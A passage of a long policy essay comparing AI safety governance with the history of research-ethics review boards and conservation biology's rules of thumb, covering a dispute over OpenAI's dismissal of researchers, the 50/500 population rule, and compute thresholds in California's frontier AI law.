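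These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can break a rule on handling information while trying to make an investigation more thorough, especially if the rules are still being written. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets also has good reasons to enforce such rules. But OpenAI has asked the public to take its word for the violations, and the researchers' letter gives only their view of their conduct. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing the messages and the policies that applied when the researchers sent them.

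Whoever is right, if people at OpenAI do not know which conversations with METR could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less. The researchers asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the organization. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, with answers due by November 13. They asked what information the three had shared and with whom, and wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

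Their letter also describes a warning first reported by *The New York Times*. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that account is accurate, the employees were free to raise the problem, but nobody was required to act on it.

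### Tenure, independent institutes and access

University researchers in bioethics and conservation biology could hope for tenure, which AI companies do not offer. An American university can generally dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause or in a financial emergency, and usually only after a hearing before other professors. The professor learns the charges and can answer them. A similar hearing would have forced OpenAI to present its evidence against the three researchers to somebody else, though it might not have saved their jobs, because a university can also punish someone for misusing confidential data.

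Tenure does not protect young researchers on short contracts, who do much of the work, and it does not guarantee anyone a grant. It also does not cover posts outside the university. When the Society for Conservation Biology dismissed its journal's editor in 2012, tenure could not have prevented the dismissal, though a tenured editor would still have had a university salary.

Researchers at independent institutes such as the Hastings Center could criticize hospitals without working for one, although they still needed donors. METR and Redwood Research play a similar role in AI safety. OpenAI could not fire Redwood's Greenblatt, and Redwood's main funding came from elsewhere. Coefficient has recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so Redwood could survive losing a lab's goodwill.

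But outside investigators learn much of what they know from people inside the labs. Bioethicists could read published experiments, interview patients and sit on hospital committees. Conservation biologists could usually count animals without a company's permission. An investigator at METR needs the lab's consent to examine an unreleased model, and often needs an employee to explain what the records mean. Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Even then, they would need OpenAI staff to be willing to answer their questions.

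## How principles became binding rules

Altman's promise to give outside evaluators access binds OpenAI only as long as the company chooses to keep it. At American hospitals, by contrast, researchers cannot begin a federally funded experiment on people until an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that judges research on human subjects, has approved it. The hospital's director cannot overrule a refusal. The boards got their power from a rule about funding, and they existed several years before the Belmont Report, though histories often trace them to its three principles.

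### The funding rule and the Belmont Report

Newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study in July 1972. Today in Civil Liberties History's *National Research Act Protects Human Research Subjects* links such revelations to a movement for formal protection of research subjects, which helps explain why Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974). But the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, then the main federal health agency, had already issued guidelines on human subjects in 1971. It turned them into regulations in May 1974, six weeks before the act became law.

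The Act directed the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to require a review board at every institution that applied for a grant to do biomedical or behavioral research on people. This mostly wrote into law what the department was already doing. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975) explained that its existing regulations needed only "minor, technical changes" to comply, such as replacing the word "committees" with "Institutional Review Boards" and making every applicant vouch for its board when it applied.

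The Act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind such research. Its 11 members were three doctors, two research scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists (including Albert Jonsen) and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. They met monthly for nearly four years. The department published their statement, *The Belmont Report*, in April 1979, and its successor, HHS, now makes it available.

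The commission chose three principles and gave each a practical use. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to, so researchers must obtain informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and increasing benefit, so somebody must weigh a study's risks against what it may achieve. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers need a good reason for choosing their subjects. The commission asked the department to adopt the whole statement as policy but recommended no specific administrative action.

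Institutional review boards (IRBs) had been compulsory for nearly five years when the Belmont Report was published in 1979, although *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), a paper on reviewing AI research, says the IRB arose from that report. The 1975 regulations already told boards to compare risks with benefits and to check consent, but not to ask whether researchers had chosen their subjects fairly. The department added that requirement when it revised the regulations in 1981. The report's principle of justice therefore changed the rules, while its other two principles mostly supplied reasons for existing rules. Those reasons were still useful, because boards often meet cases that no rule clearly covers.

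In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the core of the regulations as the Common Rule. It bars agencies from spending federal money on human research that does not meet its requirements (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary may not fund a study subject to review unless a majority of the review board has recommended it. If an institution seriously breaks the rules, the government can end its grant. Under the 1975 regulations, officials judging a new grant application could also consider an institution's past failures to protect subjects, even in studies the department had not funded.

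Earlier principles were not a condition of funding. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent its first principle, but universities faced no penalty for ignoring it, and the US government's own researchers continued the Tuskegee study for another 25 years. After 1974, a university that ignored its review board risked losing its grants. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the funding rule, since by 1974 the public also trusted doctors less.

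The funding rule does not apply to a company that pays for its own research. But a company needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell a new drug, and the agency requires board review of the trials that companies submit to it. This requirement covers much of the drug research that the funding rule misses.

### A trial before a review board

Suppose a university hospital applies for a federal grant to test a new drug for agitation in people with dementia. It plans to recruit 120 residents of a public nursing home near the campus. This is research, because the hospital has a formal plan and wants knowledge that will apply to other patients, so the project has to go to a review board. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment on a single patient, by contrast, is usually practicing medicine.

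The 1975 regulations required each review committee to have at least five members from varied backgrounds. The members could not all work for the hospital or all belong to one profession, and nobody with a conflicting interest in a study could help review it.

The board applies respect for persons by asking who can consent. Some residents will understand the trial well enough to decide. A relative or another legal representative must give permission for the others, but the commission thought researchers should still respect a resident's own objection unless the trial offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. The board would also ask who will approach the residents, because a nurse who controls their meals and medicines can pressure them without intending to.

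To apply beneficence, the board asks whether the trial creates unnecessary risk. Suppose the hospital wants weekly blood samples and the home already takes one every month. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, boards must ensure that researchers use procedures patients are already undergoing, where appropriate. The board might ask whether the monthly sample would do. It would then weigh the remaining risks, such as falls caused by drowsiness, against the relief the drug may bring and the value of the knowledge the trial may produce.

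Under the principle of justice, the board would ask why the hospital chose this home. A dementia drug has to be tested on people with dementia at some point, so involving the residents is defensible. But the hospital may have chosen them mainly because they are poor, close by and easy to recruit. Patients who live with their families could take part too. The board might also ask whether the residents could afford the drug if it worked.

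The board could approve the trial on condition that the hospital recruits more widely, drops the extra blood tests and has someone from outside the home seek consent. If the hospital rejects those conditions, it gets no federal money for the trial. The researchers can revise the plan and resubmit it. Hospital officials can overrule the board's approval of a study, but not its refusal. The board also monitors the trial once it begins and can suspend it if the drug does unexpected harm.

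### What review boards do badly

Researchers complain most about paperwork, which can seem absurd for a short questionnaire about shopping habits. The Common Rule partly addresses this by exempting some research and allowing quicker review of certain studies that carry no more than minimal risk (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2021). But somebody still has to decide which studies qualify, and a cautious university may send nearly everything to its review board.

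It is also hard to show that boards protect anyone. The funding rule applied to all applicants at once, which left no similar group of institutions without boards for comparison. Counting refusals would not help much, because researchers who expect a strict board may design safer studies from the start, and boards may also refuse harmless work. Supporters can fairly reply that the boards gave someone the power to stop a study like Tuskegee. This is a good argument for having a veto, but it is not evidence that longer consent forms make anyone safer.

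A third criticism, which matters more for AI, is that under the rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If a team builds a better system for identifying faces in crowds, a board can ask whether the people photographed gave consent, but it cannot reject the project on the grounds that a government could use the system to hunt dissidents. One reasonable defense of this limit is that a handful of people at one hospital have no mandate to decide what society should know. But the limit leaves much AI research with no ethical review, because many projects involve no human subjects in the legal sense.

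Stanford University tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues helped design. Researchers could not receive grants from a large AI program at the university until they had described their project's risks to society and discussed them with a panel drawn from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science. For example, a system meant to keep students enrolled might learn to help those who were easiest to keep rather than those most likely to leave. The researchers could respond by adding a specialist in inclusive education and testing how well the system worked for different groups.

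Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent questions back to all the large projects and 29 percent of the small ones. In a survey, 58 percent of researchers said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers show that the review changed some plans, but not that it prevented harm. Stanford had copied the most effective part of the IRB system, but the panel could review only researchers seeking that program's funding.

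AI research applies even the ordinary protections for human subjects inconsistently. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, held between 2021 and 2023. About 9 percent had collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8 percent reported independent ethical review (53.6 percent at NeurIPS and 9.9 percent at AAAI), and 17.5 percent reported consent. Some researchers had probably obtained approval without mentioning it, so the actual rates were probably higher. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that AI researchers often treat the people who label their data as workers, which can leave them without the protections given to research subjects.

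### Whether the rules can be undone

The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno thinks the protections are more fragile than they look. In *Bioethics Was Forged in Horror. It Can Be Lost the Same Way*, a 2026 interview in The MIT Press Reader, he says that medicine once managed without requiring informed consent, and that requiring it is "a decision that humanity has made". People could reverse that decision. He notes that Germany already had very good guidelines in 1931 and that the Nazis ignored them.

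Moreno worries most about international bioethics, a patchwork of commissions, professional bodies and charities that can do little to an offender except express disapproval. He thinks it depends on political will, which he sees weakening as nationalism grows. He also describes how AIDS activists appealed to personal autonomy to win a voice in how researchers ran drug trials, while opponents of vaccination now use the same principle to argue against public health measures.

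He does not name a country that has recently abolished its consent rules, and the American ones are still law. In June 2026 the eCFR's *Early termination of research support* still gave the housing department the power to end funding for research that breaks them. But an administration could weaken the system without repealing anything, by failing to investigate complaints or never ending a grant over a violation. Large cuts to research budgets would have a similar effect, since a university that receives little federal money would lose little if its funding were ended.

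### Mittelstadt's comparison of AI with medicine

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical statements about AI, and many had settled on principles similar to the four in medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this was little reassurance, because AI development lacked four things that had helped principles work in medicine: common aims and duties to clients, established professional norms, proven methods for applying principles, and legal accountability.

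Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. As of late 2026, AI developers still answer largely to employers and shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but members of the public cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. The history of review boards suggests, however, that binding rules do not require a common aim. Boards are needed because a medical researcher wants knowledge while a subject may want a cure, and those aims can conflict.

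On professional norms, Mittelstadt contrasts medicine's long tradition and detailed codes with the short, abstract codes of the main computing associations. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment that gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and found no evidence that the code of the ACM, one of these associations, influenced their decisions. Frontier labs have since developed some common practices, such as publishing safety tests with a new model. But OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers was partly about how staff may talk to an outside evaluator, which a mature profession would already have settled.

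Mittelstadt's comparison is a little unfair to AI because he describes medicine after bioethics had changed it. Some of the norms he admires developed alongside the binding rules or after them, so governments may be able to regulate AI companies that lack a long professional tradition.

Methods have changed the most. Hospitals apply principles through ethics committees, precedents and written policies, and in 2019 AI companies had no comparable methods that had been shown to work. Several leading labs now have safety frameworks, which typically name a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describe how the lab will test for it, and list the safeguards a model with that ability would need. These frameworks give labs a method for turning "avoid catastrophe" into decisions that engineers can make. They help less with fairness or dignity, because people disagree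 about what those require. It is also unknown whether the safeguards will be enough for much more capable models.

AI developers had almost no legal accountability in 2019 and have some now. Doctors can lose their licenses, and patients can sue them for negligence. Programmers generally don't need a license, and a computing association can do little more than expel them. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies, which found that codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

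Anthropic's safety policy shows how weak a voluntary commitment can be. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's organizers cited that decision.

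A serious argument for what Anthropic did is that a company that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. The federal rule on review boards avoided this problem by applying to every institution that wanted a grant, so a hospital that obeyed it did not fall behind its rivals. A pause that all the leading labs had to observe would be easier for each of them to accept.

Some AI safety practices are now legally required. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Fines for these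 providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Like the 1975 regulations, the California law lets an institution write its own procedures and then holds it to them. But under the 1975 regulations, a university had to send its procedures to the federal health department, which could reject them or demand better ones. No California official has to approve a lab's framework, and the law doesn't penalize a lab for having a lax one. The lab may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

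Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd that society licenses doctors but not the people who build systems to replace some of their judgment. Licensing individuals would be difficult, as he recognized, because hundreds of people may work on a model and none of them understands all of it. He also wanted ethics to cover whole companies and their business models. It would probably make more sense to license the company, which decides what to build and when to release it.

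### A code for people who study AI safety

Rules for companies that build AI are meant to stop them from releasing something dangerous. AI safety researchers can do a different kind of harm by giving false reassurance. If a researcher wrongly reports that a method catches deceptive behavior, a company may rely on it and release a model it should have withheld. Employees of frontier labs often both build AI and study its safety, but the two risks still need different rules.

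In July 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a code of eight principles for the research, covering openness, full reporting, claims that match the evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, adversarial testing, uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. The obligations increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses and disclose conflicts of interest. An independent team would have to test any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. If a company used such a claim to justify releasing a model, all eight principles would apply.

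Some results could help an attacker, so the code allows researchers to withhold them. A committee would have to record who might misuse the material, how likely and how serious that would be, whether editing or restricted access would solve the problem, how much to release, and when to review the decision. It would disclose publicly that it had withheld something and name its members, and outsiders could appeal. For the highest-stakes claims, the committee would be a permanent body modeled on an IRB. It would decide only what researchers may keep secret and, unlike an IRB, could not stop a study from starting.

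The case for the code relies partly on a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. The measure is also harsh, because other teams can usually repeat an experiment only after it is published. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. The text reports near-zero scores for independent verification in every group of papers, but the published averages work out at about 0.6. Full reporting and the structured treatment of uncertainty did score zero throughout. This evidence suggests a problem but is too limited to show how large it is.

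Conservation biologists adopted their own code in 2004, nineteen years after they voted to form a society. According to the Society for Conservation Biology's *Annual Report 2004*, more than 100 members from every continent helped write it, and the membership approved it unanimously. Under its 15 points, members should admit the limits of their data, disclose conflicts of interest, encourage precaution where the facts are uncertain, and refuse to let payment affect their advice. They should also try to ensure that no colleague unjustly loses a job because of conservation work.

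The society said that the code was "not a binding document". It hoped to improve behavior by making people discuss these issues, which is a modest aim and hard to check. A biologist who interviews farmers on a federal grant needs their consent under the Common Rule, whether or not the society's code also asks for it. The code also forbids the biologist from letting a mining company's fee bias a report, but it provides no penalty. Members may have approved the code unanimously partly because they risked little by doing so.

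A binding version would have had dangers too. The society could fairly have punished members for plagiarism, which can usually be proved, but punishing them for doing too little to encourage precaution would have meant enforcing one side of a scientific and political argument. The proposed AI code is better suited to enforcement because outsiders can check whether researchers meet many of its demands, such as releasing their data or having another team test the result.

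Its author, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, does not expect labs to adopt it voluntarily, because a lab that did would bear costs its rivals avoided. To get around this, he suggests that conferences and journals could refuse papers that fall short, regulators could write similar requirements into their rules, and funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

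Of these groups, funders are in the best position to copy what the American government did in 1974. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, could require independent testing across much of the field almost at once. Concentrated funding, which is dangerous in other ways, would be an advantage here. But a private foundation has no mandate from voters, and a researcher whose work it rejected might have nowhere else to go. The foundation would need outside reviewers and an appeals process.

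A funder's rule would not bind safety researchers at the frontier labs either, since they do not need grants, yet they produce much of the evidence about unreleased models. The Food and Drug Administration can enforce its rules on drug companies because they need its approval before they sell a new drug. Neither California's law nor the AI Act requires a lab to get a regulator's permission before it releases a general-purpose model, so no official has an equivalent chance to refuse untested evidence.

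## Acting before the evidence is complete

A regulator with the power to refuse weak evidence would still need a way to decide when nobody has strong evidence. Indonesian officials faced this problem when they planned parks in Western New Guinea that included two large areas no biologist had visited. Soulé, who got the story from the ecologist Jared Diamond, wrote that agencies were asking biologists where to put parks, how big to make them and how many animals a population needed, often in a hurry for political reasons. An official who has to finish a map can do little with the answer that it depends on the species. Conservation biologists therefore turned incomplete theory into simple rules that managers could apply. Sridhar asked Soulé in 2019 whether he would change what he had written about acting before all the facts are known, and Soulé said he would not.

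### How the 50/500 rule works

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population's effective size should not fall below 50 in the short term or 500 in the long term. Effective size is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one does. In the idealized population, numbers stay constant and every animal has the same chance of passing on its genes. Real populations don't meet these conditions. In a herd of 50 deer with five breeding stags and 45 hinds, half the genes in the next generation come from the five stags, and the effective size is only 4 × 5 × 45 / 50, or 18.

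Every animal carries two copies of each gene, so N animals carry 2N copies. If the next generation draws its genes at random from those copies, two draws pick the same copy with probability 1/(2N). A population can expect to lose the same share of its genetic variation each generation. Variation here means the chance that two copies of a gene differ. After t generations, the share remaining is (1 − 1/(2N))^t. At N = 50, the expected loss is 1 percent per generation and about 10 percent over ten generations. At N = 500, it is 0.1 percent per generation and about 1 percent over ten. These figures leave out new variation from mutation or from animals arriving from elsewhere.

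| Effective size (N) | Lost per generation | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The figure of 50 was meant to prevent inbreeding depression, the drop in survival and fertility that follows when relatives mate. *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* (Jamieson and Allendorf, 2012) traces it to farming, where animal breeders had noticed that selection could not offset the damage once inbreeding rose by 2 to 3 percent a generation. Franklin assumed that wild animals might suffer more and set their limit at 1 percent. Inbreeding rises by 1/(2N) a generation in a population of effective size N, so a 1 percent limit gives N = 50.

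The figure of 500 was meant to preserve a population's ability to adapt to new conditions. Chance removes genetic variation in every generation and mutation slowly adds it, so the two balance at some population size. Franklin estimated that size from mutation rates for the number of bristles on a fruit fly's abdomen.

Managers count animals but rarely know the effective population size. An early review found that it averaged about a tenth of the number of animals, so an effective size of 500 corresponded to roughly 5,000 animals. But the ratio ranged from 0.00001 in a marine mollusk to more than 0.3 in some slow-breeding species. At those extremes, an effective size of 500 would take 50 million mollusks or fewer than 1,700 of the slow breeders.

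The rule also influenced the Red List, the main international register of threatened species. One Red List criterion sets population limits of 250 for critically endangered species and 2,500 for endangered ones. The rule gives the same numbers if the effective population size is a fifth of the count.

Some scientists went further and used the long-term figure as a general minimum for survival. They proposed a benchmark of 5,000 animals and warned that agencies with targets of a few hundred might be managing species toward extinction. Jamieson and Allendorf objected that this confused the two halves of the rule. Inbreeding can kill animals within a few generations, while a loss of adaptability matters over a much longer period. Hunters, habitat loss or introduced predators usually drive a species extinct well before then.

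Their example is the saddleback, a New Zealand forest bird. Predators introduced by settlers wiped it out on the South Island by the early 1900s, although the birds there had much more genetic variation than those on a small island offshore. The island birds survived because rats had not reached them. When rats arrived in the 1960s, conservationists moved 36 birds to two rat-free islands, 21 to one and 15 to the other. Their descendants now number more than 2,000. Anyone who believed a population below 50 could not recover would have given up on the species. The case shows that a manager with limited money should have spent it on keeping rats out before worrying about genes. It does not show that small populations are safe, and disease has already appeared among the saddlebacks at some sites.

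### The proposal to double both numbers

Geneticists had questioned the rule long before that. Rogstad and Pelikan describe two analyses from 1995, one recommending an effective size of at least 100 and the other at least 5,000. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) made the most direct challenge in *Genetics in conservation management*, where they proposed raising the rule's thresholds from 50 to 100 and from 500 to 1,000.

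Frankham and his coauthors first put a time limit on the first number, 50. Franklin and Soulé had written "short term", but Frankham knew from talking to them that they had meant about five generations, which is a couple of years for a mouse and more than a century for an elephant. Over five generations at N = 50, inbreeding reaches about 5 percent (F = 0.05). A review of studies of wild populations had estimated that each animal carries a hidden load of 12 "lethal equivalents", meaning enough harmful mutations to kill it 12 times over if they took full effect. Under the standard formula, the share of fitness (the overall ability to survive and breed) that remains is e^(−6F), where 6 is half of 12. With F at 0.05, this is 0.74, so the population loses 26 percent of its fitness.

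Since 1980, researchers had also found inbreeding depression in many laboratory populations with effective sizes of 50 or more, including houseflies kept at about 90 for five generations. The damage is generally greater in the wild, where conditions are harsher. In one wildflower experiment, a 5 percent rise in inbreeding raised the share of populations that died out from 25 to 69 percent.

Frankham and colleagues suggested that managers accept a loss of at most 10 percent, a judgment about how much harm is tolerable that they based on a similar target for captive breeding. Their calculation then gives a minimum of 142, but they recommended "at least 100" because data were scarce and natural selection might remove some of the harmful mutations. By the same formula, a population of 100 would lose about 14 percent, so the new number was also a compromise.

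For the second number, they argued that bristles were the wrong trait to study. A fly's survival hardly depends on how many it has, and traits that do affect survival and breeding lose useful variation more easily.

Franklin, Allendorf and Jamieson replied with a letter titled "The 50/500 rule is still valid". In *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*, Frankham's group repeated its figures and called for the Red List limits to double as well. The group added that the evidence might justify more than doubling the effective population sizes. The journal let the group answer only one of the comments it had published, so the group posted its answer to another on a preprint server, according to *50/500 or 100/1000 debate not about time frame* (2014), a post on Bradshaw's blog, ConservationBytes.

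Ten years later, *Global assessment of effective population sizes* (Clarke, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reported that guidelines still recommended 50 and 500. The global biodiversity agreement that governments adopted in 2022 has an indicator for the proportion of populations with an effective size above 500. If its parties raised that figure to 1,000, some countries' scores would fall even if they had lost no animals, so those countries now have a reason to resist a change that geneticists might favor.

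The dispute was still productive because Franklin had published his reasoning step by step. His critics could say exactly which inputs they rejected, replace the breeders' rule of thumb with data from the wild, and recalculate. The 2014 paper also made the good point, in the rule's defense, that when scientists decline to generalize, politicians and officials usually decide without them.

### One large reserve or several small ones

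Jared Diamond had proposed a rule in 1975 that turned out less well. Ecologists knew that large islands hold more species than small ones, and nature reserves surrounded by farmland resemble islands. Diamond concluded that one large reserve was better than several small ones with the same total area. In 1980 an international conservation strategy reproduced his design rules as advice to governments.

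The theory did not support that conclusion. Suppose a large reserve holds 100 species. In a common version of the relationship between area and species, the number of species is proportional to area raised to the power of 0.25, so a reserve half the size holds about 84. If two half-size reserves contain the same 84 species, the large one is better. But if they have only 60 species in common, together they hold 84 + 84 − 60, or 108. The two small reserves hold more species than the large one whenever they share fewer than 68, and the theory does not predict how many they will share. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele made essentially this objection in 1976, four years before the international strategy appeared.

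In 1985 Soulé reported a consensus that several small sites can hold as many species as one large site if animals and plants can move freely between them. He added that species generally die out faster in small sites. A fire or storm can destroy every patch of a habitat in a small reserve at once, and large carnivores need more room than most large reserves provide. The answer therefore depends on whether one counts the species present when a park opens or those still there a century later. Soulé and Simberloff, who had taken different sides, were then writing a paper on the subject together.

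Diamond's advice was reasonable for wolves and tigers, but a government that took it literally might have refused to protect scattered small wetlands, each with its own rare plants. Unlike the 50/500 rule, which specified the harm each number was meant to prevent, "large is better" left unclear whether the goal was more species now or fewer extinctions later, and ecologists spent years arguing over partly different questions.

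### Adaptive management and evidence-based conservation

Conservationists developed two ways of correcting early advice. The first, adaptive management, treats each decision as a test. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set it out in a 1978 book. Managers write down competing explanations of how a population behaves, choose an action, predict its effect under each explanation, count the animals afterward, and use the result in the next decision.

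The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting seasons in this way since 1995. Biologists disagreed about whether hunting adds to duck deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway, so the agency kept a model of each possibility. Suppose it starts by giving each model a weight of 50 percent, and the spring count turns out to be three times as likely under the first model as under the second. The weights become 75 and 25 percent. If the next year's count favors the first model by the same ratio, they become 90 and 10 percent. The agency can open a season every year while biologists still disagree, and it gradually relies more on the model that predicts better.

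This works for ducks because the agency makes the same decision every year and surveys the birds regularly. Managers also need a budget for the surveys and must be willing to admit that an official policy is partly an experiment. In Indonesia, development soon fixed the boundaries of the parks, so the government's planners could learn from a mistake but could hardly correct it. When a decision is that hard to reverse, it makes more sense to allow a wide margin for error at the start.

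The second correction, evidence-based conservation, took medicine as its model. In the early 2000s, British ecologists including William Sutherland and Andrew Pullin argued that managers relied too heavily on tradition and personal experience, much as doctors once had. They and others began to search systematically for every study of a given measure, such as removing rats from an island. They judged how well each study was done and published summaries that managers could use. Trials of conservation measures are the best material for these reviews. Frankham's recalculation benefited from the same kind of work, because the estimate of 12 lethal equivalents combined results from many populations.

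A review can only summarize the studies that exist, which is a serious limit when, for example, only two people have studied a rare frog. Reviews also take time, which conservationists usually have. Because AI models change so quickly, AI safety would probably gain less from reviews than from adaptive management, in which researchers use each new model to check their last prediction.

### Precaution and the people who resist it

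Neither correction helps much before the first results arrive. Stirling and Burgman (2021), in *Strengthening conservation science as a crisis discipline*, recommend the precautionary principle for threats that are highly uncertain and irreversible. Under this principle, a lack of proof is not a reason to delay action against serious harm. They think it gives decision-makers practical guidance where numerical risk assessment fails.

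They criticize those who resist precaution, including powerful interests in politics. They also argue that science makes matters worse because some disciplines have more standing than others and researchers compete for personal credit. In their view, the results are less rigor under uncertainty, a weaker response to crises and more influence for interests that were already powerful. They recommend that scientists openly acknowledge these pressures, share data, review papers without knowing who wrote them, and work with other disciplines as equals.

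The dispute over 50/500 offers some support for this. Frankham and colleagues observed that ecologists tend to stress how species differ, while geneticists look for what they have in common, so a panel drawn from only one of those groups would probably have reached a predictable answer. But precaution would not have settled the matter, because someone would still have had to compare the harms on each side. A higher minimum population size protects against underestimating the danger, but it also puts more species on the threatened list when there may be no more money to save them. People can lose their land or livelihood when a park is made larger, and Soulé wrote that advisers should consider the effects on indigenous peoples and the local economy.

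AI meets the condition under which Stirling and Burgman recommend precaution. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that general-purpose AI lacks the numerical risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. The paper also argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and organizations that use a model. If so, no measurement of the model alone could show that the system is safe.

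### A provisional number in AI law

Lawmakers needed a quick way to decide which AI models deserved attention, and they settled on the amount of computation used in training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review.

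The law is meant to prevent catastrophe, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can calculate the chance of that from a training plan, but a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the resulting clarity but concedes that the definition could be better. Computation is a stand-in for danger, much as effective population size is a stand-in for extinction risk. But Franklin derived an effective population size of 50 from a tolerable rate of inbreeding, whereas there seems to be no published calculation that derives 10^26 operations from a tolerable risk of catastrophe.

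Training compute is already failing as a stand-in for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, so California's broad way of counting would not put those models above the threshold. Anthropic had expected otherwise in March 2025, when it told Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

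Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, noted that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. But the law requires a published report only for new models above the line. On a plain reading, a company could release one of the world's most capable models without publishing a report if the model fell below the line, and a company that trained only such models would fall outside the law altogether.

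The main reason is that developers keep finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. Nesov guessed that the methods that became available in 2026 reduced the computation needed by about a factor of three. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 10^26, and after another improvement of the same size, about 3.3 × 10^25. A fixed line therefore exempts increasingly capable models as methods improve. More small companies will also be able to cross it as computing gets cheaper.

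David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, raised the second problem when Anthropic proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold about 100 times below the leading models. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakened that argument by showing that some models that advanced the frontier were much closer to the threshold. But Sacks was right that a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. A minimum revenue, like the one in California's law, can exempt the smallest ones.

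One alternative is to measure something closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. This resembles adaptive management, because permission to continue depends on what the lab has learned. Unlike a count of operations, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but wrote that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

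### Who can change the number

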